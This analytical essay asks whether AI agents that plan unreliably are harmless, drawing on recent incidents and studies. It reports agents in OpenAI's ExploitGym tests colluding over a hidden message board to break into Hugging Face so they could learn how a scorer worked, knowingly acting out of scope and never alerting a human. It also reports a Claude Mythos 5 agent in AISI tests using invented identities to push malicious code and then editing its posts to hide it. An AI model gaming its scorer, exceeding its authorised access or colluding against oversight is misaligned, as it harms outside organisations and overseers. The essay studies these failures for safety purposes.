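Anthropic began its review because of a much larger incident at OpenAI, which had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting specified weaknesses in software. Over a weekend in July 2026, the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

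Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and the three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

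Most of the agents hoped that something stored at Hugging Face would show how an automated scorer worked. They already had a shortcut to the answers to their exercises, but believed the scorer would reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live system and downloaded four private code repositories.

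The agents' own reasoning suggests that they understood what they were doing, although some early coverage gave the opposite impression. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that they may not have considered it cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, Wijk and colleagues quoted one agent that wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked system and ask for access, and the agent that had proposed it complied. But of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in, and none tried to alert a human.

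The agents were reckless but, in this respect, hardly erratic. Nearly every agent that met the same situation took the same unauthorised action, whereas random slips would have affected only some of them.

It is harder to say that the agents had no goal beyond the assignment. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some wrecked their own runs in experiments that could only help others, though nobody had assigned them to do either. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain this behavior. The agents' aims still grew out of the exercises and the training, so "reckless" seems the right word, but the genie comparison fits less well here than elsewhere.

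(The evidence has an awkward weakness. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to go through it. They say they can't rule out that these agents misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they write that it removed nothing important beyond what they flag.)

### What drove the agents, and what might have stopped them

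OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22%, have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents looked for other routes mostly when they could not solve an exercise the intended way. OpenAI also found cases in which training had rewarded the research model for getting round a broken or missing tool by unintended means, and this behaviour became more frequent during at least part of its training.

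Capping an agent's competence gives it more occasions to try something it shouldn't, because it finds more of its tasks impossible. The cap also makes the agent worse at whatever it tries. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the forbidden action is, and deleting a file that is in the way takes far less skill than breaking into a company.

The forbidden route at Hugging Face was hard, because the agents had no direct access to the internet and had to exploit previously unknown flaws in other software to get it. The attack ended about three days after they obtained their first working passwords. Nobody had planned those three days in advance, and many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them, but they divided the work, appointed coordinators and handed over their notes when their time ran out. A limit on the agents' ability to devise new methods would probably have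 prevented the intrusion, but a limit on how long each agent could keep a plan going might not have, because the message board did that for them, much as GTG-1002's framework did for Claude. Unreliability was no great obstacle either, since hundreds of agents could soon make use of one agent's success.

People could have stopped the Hugging Face breach earlier. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June about agents in a similar evaluation, but the staff on call advised there was no need to halt the run. A week later, agents overloaded an internal service and knocked it out. OpenAI made fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

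### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

None of these incidents gives a usable rate, because companies searched enormous collections of runs for known kinds of trouble. AISI came closer to one by accident in late July 2026, while testing seven models on two of its cyber ranges with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs.

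| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The intervals are valid only if the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the intervals show. The 8% figure also isn't a rate for ordinary use, since the public can't get these models in this configuration, and AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

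In the worst sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. This was a fairly long plan that took other people's reactions into account, and a model that couldn't plan would not have got nearly so far.

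The test was partly to blame. OpenAI points out that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but never told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI accepts both points but adds that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

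### More runs, more accidents

The number of accidents depends on use as well as on how careful each agent is:

Expected harm = rate of incidents per run × number of runs × average severity of an incident

If agents cause an incident in 10% of runs and people start 1,000 runs, there will be about 100 incidents. If the rate falls to 1% while use grows a hundredfold, there will be about 1,000 incidents, even though each run is a tenth as likely to cause one. To keep the total steady, the rate has to fall by the same factor as use grows.

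In preliminary experiments from OpenAI's investigation, the model's tendency to break into out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That is a large improvement, but an equally large increase in the number of runs would cancel the reduction in the number of break-ins.

Very low incident rates can still leave many victims. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, or around 43 per million. The rate would be higher if only runs with real internet access were counted. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If "billions" means at least two billion, that is roughly one organisation for every 20 million runs. The comparison is rough because hundreds of runs can hit the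 same organisation and the search was still going on, but a customer would be unlikely to notice a fault that rare in their own work.

Average severity can also be misleading. Suppose 999 incidents cost $1,000 each and one costs $10 million. That one incident accounts for about 91% of the damage. A long run of minor accidents is therefore weak evidence about expected harm, which may depend almost entirely on an event that hasn't happened yet.

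A limit on agents' planning competence would affect these three factors differently. Agents would blunder more often, but incidents that take skill would be less severe. The number of runs might also fall, because people give less work to an agent that keeps failing. This last effect is the best reassurance for someone who doubts that agents will plan reliably, but it hasn't kept agents away from live databases and real mailboxes.

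### Were these just failures of permissions and backups?

A natural objection is that this has little to do with AI. An agent shouldn't have permission to delete a live database, and a company should have backups that can restore the data. Interns and badly written scripts have deleted databases too. After Lemkin's accident, Replit said it would separate test databases from live ones, a precaution most engineers would have recommended beforehand. Anthropic says its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope.

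The objection is correct about the two deletions. Better permissions would have prevented them with little effort, and anyone who runs an agent should start there. But the objection doesn't support the claim that poor planners are harmless. If people are safe because somebody restricted what the agent could access, the restriction is protecting them, not the agent's inability to plan.

The objection also has limits. An agent needs permissions to be useful, and the more work people want from it, the more it has to be able to change. Backups can restore deleted data, but they can't make stolen data private again. The people harmed are often not the ones who set the permissions. Services Australia never chose to give an OpenAI agent any permissions, and the companies whose systems ran Mythos 5's package made no such choice either. Each depended on the care of a laboratory it may never have dealt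 with.

The agents at Hugging Face got past the permissions there. In AISI's test, the institute says, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A maintainer looked closely at a stranger's code and rejected it. That worked, but it is a weak defence against agents that can produce thousands of such requests.

### Which premise the incidents damage

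People often cite the most dramatic cases first against those who dismiss AI risk. These cases weaken the dismissal mainly by undermining its first premise, that language models lack reliable planning competence. It is hard to describe agents as unable to plan when they chain together unknown flaws, divide up the work and invent false identities to win a stranger's trust. They weren't reliable, since most of their projects at OpenAI failed, but they were far more competent than the premise suggests.

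The same cases are weak evidence against the second premise, that serious harm requires reliable planning. Someone who accepts it can say that the Hugging Face attack took a great deal of planning, as they would expect. A counterexample has to involve little planning and serious harm, and the documented accidents with agents don't quite provide one. The two deletions, the Medicare portal incident and Opus 4.7's break-ins involved little planning, but the known damage was modest.

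But the harm was modest for reasons that had nothing to do with planning. Deleting a hospital's drug charts takes no more planning than deleting a list of executives. Automated trading software with no planning competence has caused ruinous losses because of what its owners had connected it to. A defender of the second premise could reply that nobody would give an agent like Lemkin's that kind of access. That may be true, but then the premise depends on people continuing to be careful, and they face commercial pressure to give agents more access as the agents improve.

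## Whether an incompetent system's failures are random or directed

The agents at Hugging Face nearly all went wrong in the same way, but only a few of the runs in AISI's test went wrong at all. Failures look like accidents if they differ from run to run, and like the pursuit of a wrong aim if they recur. If a system that plans badly fails mostly at random, that would be somewhat reassuring about takeover, because even thousands of unrelated mistakes don't amount to a coordinated attempt to take control. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks repeatedly to study how they fail.

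### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's five authors, had raised the question in an essay three years earlier, while he worked at Google Brain (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). He pointed out that the usual story of AI takeover depends on an unstated assumption that a machine much smarter than people would also pursue a single goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. He doubted this because humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and also "total hot messes". He hypothesized instead that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

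Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey of researchers he knew. Some of them drew up a list of 60 organisms, people, institutions and machine-learning models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six different people ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal would explain each entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, though, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment.

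He also listed ways the result could mislead, and one of them seriously weakens his conclusion. A smarter system may be less coherent and still better at achieving its objectives, because its effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with ten times the capability and half the coherence would be five times as effective.

A LessWrong commenter took *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* to assume that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more "coherent in planning", and called that argument "obviously wrong". The assumption is very close to premise 2, with coherence in place of reliability, and the survey suggests a counterexample. Its raters judged smarter creatures less coherent than simpler ones, yet people have driven many simpler species extinct. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*,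 Jakub proposed asking how much influence a system exerts on its environment. That is closer to what makes a system dangerous, although coherence presumably affects how much influence a system can build up.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

The 2026 study replaced the raters' opinions with a standard piece of statistics. Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Its bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and its variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. Together they make up the average squared error:

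Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

If the right answer is 0, three systems might compare like this:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 or −1, equally often | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

The system that always answers 2 and the one that alternates between 2 and −2 are equally wrong on average, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction. Averaging many answers reduces variance but not bias, so it doesn't help the system that always answers 2. If the system in the last row gives 16 independent answers and reports their average, its variance falls from 4 to 0.25 while its squared bias stays at 1. Its error drops to 1.25 and its error-incoherence to 0.2.

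The measure gives odd results when an outcome is simply right or wrong. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and a model succeeds on a fraction q of its runs, then its error is 1 − q, its squared bias is (1 − q)² and its variance is q(1 − q), so its error-incoherence is q. A model that passes a test 90% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on that test, and one that never passes has an error-incoherence of 0. Over a whole set of tests, the measure shows whether failures fall mostly on tests the model sometimes passes or on tests it never passes.

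### What Hägele and colleagues found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models in several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general academic subjects), coding tasks from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as whether the model would resist being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples for each question or task. They also trained very small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

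In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained the pattern. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

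Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest. Errors on the hardest questions also became less consistent with size in Google's Gemma 3, but not in Meta's Llama 3. In the small imitation models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers took this to mean that the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

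Averaging worked as the theory predicts. When the researchers combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed put. This remedy is rarely available to an agent, which can't delete a sixteenth of a database and usually can't reset the world to try again. (Several copies could vote before an irreversible action, but somebody would have to know in advance which actions deserve a vote.)

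The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI consistently pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### The dispute over the word "incoherent"

The study met a hostile reception on LessWrong. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that its technical definition of "incoherent" had little to do with what people normally mean by the word. Under that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores as almost perfectly incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question counts as highly coherent.

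One author accepted the point about the broken program but thought the nearly perfect model would be much better to have. If that model did pursue an aim it wasn't trained for, the aim would at least differ from one run to the next.

RobertM also objected that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks the ability to be right. This is a serious problem for treating low error-incoherence as a sign of a wrong aim. For example, the METR tasks that a model failed on every run have an error-incoherence of 0, the same as a determined saboteur would get, but the model probably failed most of them only because they were too hard.

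The paper's authors conceded some points. One replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The abstract on the ICLR conference's page for *The Hot Mess of AI* describes the models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised abstract describes their failures as becoming more incoherent instead. The revised blog post calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures and describes the relationship between incoherence and intelligence as "inconsistent".

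These changes fix the wording but keep the authors' main prediction, which they still defend. RobertM objected that nobody can extrapolate from such small models to superintelligence. One author replied that trends measured in small systems have often held in much larger ones, and that he trusts them more than thought experiments. That is reasonable when the trend is clear, but here the effect of size depends on the experiment, so it isn't obvious which trend to extrapolate.

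### Whether larger models are really less consistent

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the study's raw data and found that its measure, error-incoherence, can rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. On multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. If the most common answer is correct, every mistake counts as variance. A model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1, and a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once scores 0.125.

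Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The smaller model gives the same wrong answer every time to five questions and is right eight times out of ten on each of the others. It makes 60 mistakes, and 10 of its answers differ from its usual answer to the question, so its error-incoherence is 10/60, or about 0.17. The larger model gives the same wrong answer every time to one question and is right nine times out of ten on each of the rest. It makes 19 mistakes and differs from its usual answer 9 times, so its error-incoherence is 9/19, or about 0.47. The larger model is far more accurate and slightly more consistent, but its error-incoherence is nearly three times as high.

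Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures of consistency to the same data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones by all four measures in all three families. The result was the same for the science questions.

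Both findings can be true. Larger models contradict themselves less often, and in some model families a larger share of their remaining mistakes is random. For accident risk, the number of mistakes matters more than the share that is random, and that number is falling.

The result about length is harder to dismiss in this way. The measure rose as reasoning got longer, while accuracy fell. If it merely tracked accuracy, it would have fallen too. But Graham and colleagues found that a model whose answers split evenly among three options also scores high, at 0.94, so part of the rise may come from models guessing when they don't know the answer. We can infer little from a model's guesses on a chemistry question about what an agent would do with access to a chemical plant.

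### Why long attempts might scatter

Another critic on LessWrong accepted the correlation between length and scatter but doubted that it reveals anything about the models. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, whereas a long chain can reach almost any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions, and splitting the attempts at the median length doesn't rule this out.

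The objection is plausible, and the experiments can't settle it. The cause of the scatter is crucial for predicting whether better training will remove it, but hardly matters for predicting how an agent will fail on a long job, because if long jobs offer more ways to go wrong, agents will go wrong in more ways.

Another post argued that the study lumps together three failures with different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received long ago. It may never look for information that would have revealed a danger. Or it may have all the relevant information and take the harmful action anyway. To tell these apart, the post proposed repeating the instruction just before the decision, giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information, and seeing which failures remain. Its author expected lost instructions to account for most of the scatter and harmful actions taken with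 full information to be the rarest of the three.

Nobody seems to have run that test, but the distinction is useful. If Yue's explanation is right, her emptied mailbox looks like the result of a lost instruction. Some of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that the target was off limits, so the agents had the relevant information. The kind of failure that the post's author expected to be rarest therefore caused the largest incident of the year.

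### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on length with models released in 2026. The closest work is the main study by Graham and colleagues, which addressed a different question. To rule out ambiguous questions and a lack of preference as reasons for a model's differing answers, they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups.

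The 16 ordinary models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question. Each kept to a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. So the newer models were very consistent when the question was clear and the answer short. But the researchers concede that their idea of a clear-cut question tends to match what developers train models to answer. The test also involved no tools or long tasks, so it provides little evidence about how consistent an agent would be several hours into a job.

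They got very different results from versions of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on narrow sets of bad examples, using methods that safety researchers use to study misaligned models. One of these, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times to describe itself. Asked about unintended goals, it claimed in one answer to seek maximum power and in another to want to make the world a better place.

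Some of these models had also lost general ability, which may explain part of the confusion. Even so, the result weakens one source of evidence about directed failure, because a misaligned model made this way may be a poor stand-in for one that consistently pursues a single wrong aim. It doesn't show that every misaligned model would be erratic. For the two models trained on politically slanted economics, mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored normal consistency.

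### What scattered failures make less likely

One commenter on RobertM's post made a good case that the measure has some bearing on takeover. A capable system with a wrong aim would usually have no reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore evidence against such an aim. The commenter thought it fair to call this "extremely weak evidence" about far more capable AI, and that seems about right.

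Random failure also hampers long schemes. Suppose an agent adopts a particular wrong aim in 20% of its sessions, and a scheme needs ten sessions in a row to pursue it. If the sessions are independent, the chance of this is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if each session reads notes from the one before and continues what they describe, the chance is close to 20%. Long schemes are therefore this unlikely only when sessions are independent, and agents in both the Hugging Face and AISI incidents found ways to pass messages to others.

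The measure also compares separate runs, so it can miss persistence within a single run. In the run with the invented identities in AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 pursued one wrong aim at length. Yet if each run counts as acceptable or not, the model's nine bad runs out of 43 give an error-incoherence of 0.79, which looks like the hot mess. One of the authors, replying to the critics, said the study hadn't examined consistency within a single run.

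On the same scoring, the agents on the Hugging Face message board have an error-incoherence below 0.1, because nearly all of them joined the attack. They were reading one another's messages, so these weren't independent samples. This result fits Hägele and colleagues' main finding less well than it fits their warning that training towards a badly chosen objective remains a problem, and that errors in the objective could come to dominate as models improve. A system can lack reliable planning competence and still fail in one direction if its training pushed it that way, as OpenAI's training may have done here.

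Error-incoherence measures the share of error that is random, not how much harm the errors do or whether anyone can undo them. An accounting agent that overcharged every customer by $10 would have an error-incoherence of 0. Over 1,000 runs it would cost customers $10,000, and refunds would fix the error. Another agent might complete 999 runs perfectly and destroy records worth $10 million in the other one. If each run counts as right or wrong, its error-incoherence would be 0.999.

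Sohl-Dickstein thought incoherence would be less of a surprise than a hidden aim, because it would be obvious at every stage of development. That holds for models that are often incoherent, but a test with 30 samples has a 97% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

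## Harms that need no plan from the system

Many AI systems are involved in harm without taking actions of their own. They produce a picture, a reply or a decision, and the harm comes from what people or other software do with it. By contrast, an agent that goes wrong once in 1,000 runs still has to act before anyone gets hurt.

We can identify these harms by imagining that a system involved in some harm loses all its planning competence. It can still produce one good output at a time but can't choose an output for the sake of a later one. Its circumstances stay the same, including its users, access, authority and the number of people it reaches. This removal test is stricter than any limit the sceptics propose, because most of them claim only that language models plan unreliably. If a harm would still occur without any planning, no limit on planning competence protects anyone from it, and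 premise 2 (that serious harm requires reliable planning) is false for that harm.

### Sexual images made with Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress real women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

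Estimates differ on how many of the pictures were sexual. Conger and colleagues ran two image-recognition models over 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million pictures, or 41% of the total, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 and estimated just over three million, or 65%. Its figure includes pictures of men and children, and of people in underwear or swimwear. For comparison, one of the largest websites for faked sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

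The group's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Sampling error alone puts the total between about 18,500 and 27,500, and an image could meet the group's definition without meeting a legal one. Even a tenth as many images would still be a grave harm to the children in them.

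Removing Grok's planning competence would not have prevented any of this, since each picture took one request and one output. The users hardly needed to plan either, because a request could be a single sentence. In the biology trials, by contrast, a person had to turn the model's help into weeks of laboratory work.

The number of images fell when X restricted who could use the tool. On 8 January it limited image creation to paying users, and a week later it said that nobody could prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Neither change applied to Grok's own app and website. By the campaign group's count, reported in Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*, 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly visible on X on 15 January. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images after users had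 warned it that the subjects didn't consent, according to The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX*.

Legal responsibility for the images is still unsettled, although their existence and rough number are well established. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* refers to content that "may amount to" intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Three weeks later Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. In October the inquiry reached the stage at which Ofcom decides whether X met its legal duties, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A European Commission investigation was still open in December, according to Vergnolle.

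In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November, alleging that it profited from the feature and misled consumers about its safety. More than a dozen individuals have also sued. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing the company, which argues that obviously fictitious images can't breach anyone's privacy. The company is itself suing at least two users whom it accuses of making child abuse images.

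### Chatbots and suicide

The deaths behind a series of lawsuits are a graver harm, but the chatbot's role in them is much less certain. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, later discussed suicidal thoughts with it, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him detailed instructions. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and attributes it to his misuse of the product, whose terms forbid users to ask for such advice. The company also says he had told ChatGPT that he'd had suicidal thoughts since he was 11.

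Orlins writes in *Objection* that the complaint also alleges OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, while the conversations continued. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards by claiming to be creating a character. The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

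Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions that led to psychiatric care. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another suit, by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October 2026, including one by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

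The families who sue claim that a chatbot contributed to one person's death, which can be true even if the product does more good than harm in total. Their lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides overall. At the worldwide rate of roughly nine per 100,000 people a year, about 9,000 of every 100 million users would die by suicide each year anyway, and some of them will have talked to a chatbot about it. Chatbots may also talk some people out of suicide.

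The Habib family alleges that over three months ChatGPT steered their son from the writings of Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If this is true, a chatbot with no ability to plan could probably have done the same. Each reply affects what the user writes next, so a system that merely fits its replies to what the user has written so far can go a long way in one direction without aiming for a destination.

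Some planning might have helped. The family's complaint is largely about an omission. They say that nobody warned them during the 23 days between the night their son asked ChatGPT about ending his life and his death. A system that could anticipate where such a conversation was heading and bring in a person would have had a better chance of preventing his death than a purely reactive one.

### Persuasion

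As far as anyone has shown, nobody had given the chatbot in these cases an aim for the conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave models the aim of changing a stranger's mind. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or a model as the persuader and did not tell them which. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

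The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in each group of experts could win up to £1,000. The debaters, four of whom had been world champions, chose the issues and were paid to research them. Some came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could study the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | Models' lead (points) |
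|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison with models in the same experiment, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

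A conversation aimed at persuasion can be a planning problem under the formal definition. Each message is an action that changes the state, which includes the listener's opinion, and the goal is agreement. A skilled persuader might win a small concession early because a later argument will depend on it.

But the models seem to have won mainly by saying more, rather than through that kind of foresight. Their messages averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect among the 13 groups they compared, and inaccurate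 claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

Planning may have contributed to two of the results. The slowed-down models still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, and the experiments don't show how. In the donation experiment, participants also rated the model well above the fundraisers on "commitment escalation", which means working up from small commitments to larger ones and is about as close to planning as a ten-minute chat allows. But they rated the model higher on all seven tactics in the survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that these ratings may only reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

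In a cleaner test, a program would send claims from a fixed list, as many and as fast as the models did, regardless of what the listener wrote. If the program did nearly as well as the models, planning could hardly explain the effect. On the evidence so far, most of the effect would probably remain without planning.

Whether the effect is a serious harm depends on how it is used. Raising money for a children's charity is harmless, but the same method does harm when a fraudster or a dishonest campaign uses it. Listeners' own judgment offers little protection, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

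However, the effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. A lasting two-point shift could decide a close election, but only if a campaign got a large share of voters to chat with its model for 15 minutes, which the researchers paid participants to do.

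### Simple software with authority

Older programs with no planning competence have had the power to make decisions about people, which Grok and ChatGPT did not have. These older programs therefore come close to a real-life version of the removal test.

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and honestly claimed benefits while out of work for the other six, the software calculated an income of $1,000 for every fortnight, including the ones without work, and so produced a debt. The person then had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years before.

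Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia, approving a settlement in 2021, said the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.73 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that amount. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "crude and cruel". It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide while facing such debts.

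In a similar affair in the Netherlands, the tax authority used a slightly more sophisticated program, a model that learned from past cases, to score claims for childcare benefit. The program only produced the scores, and officials checked the claims with high ones. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality in this process was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials often demanded full repayment over small mistakes, which left thousands of families in serious financial trouble, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

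Robodebt did its damage over years, whereas Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the signal meant to start the new function started an old one. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003, and it no longer shut off once it had traded enough. While processing 212 small customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market and traded more than 397 million shares. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

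Programs can also do damage together even when each one works as its owner intended. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, according to a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, one firm's program sold futures contracts at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

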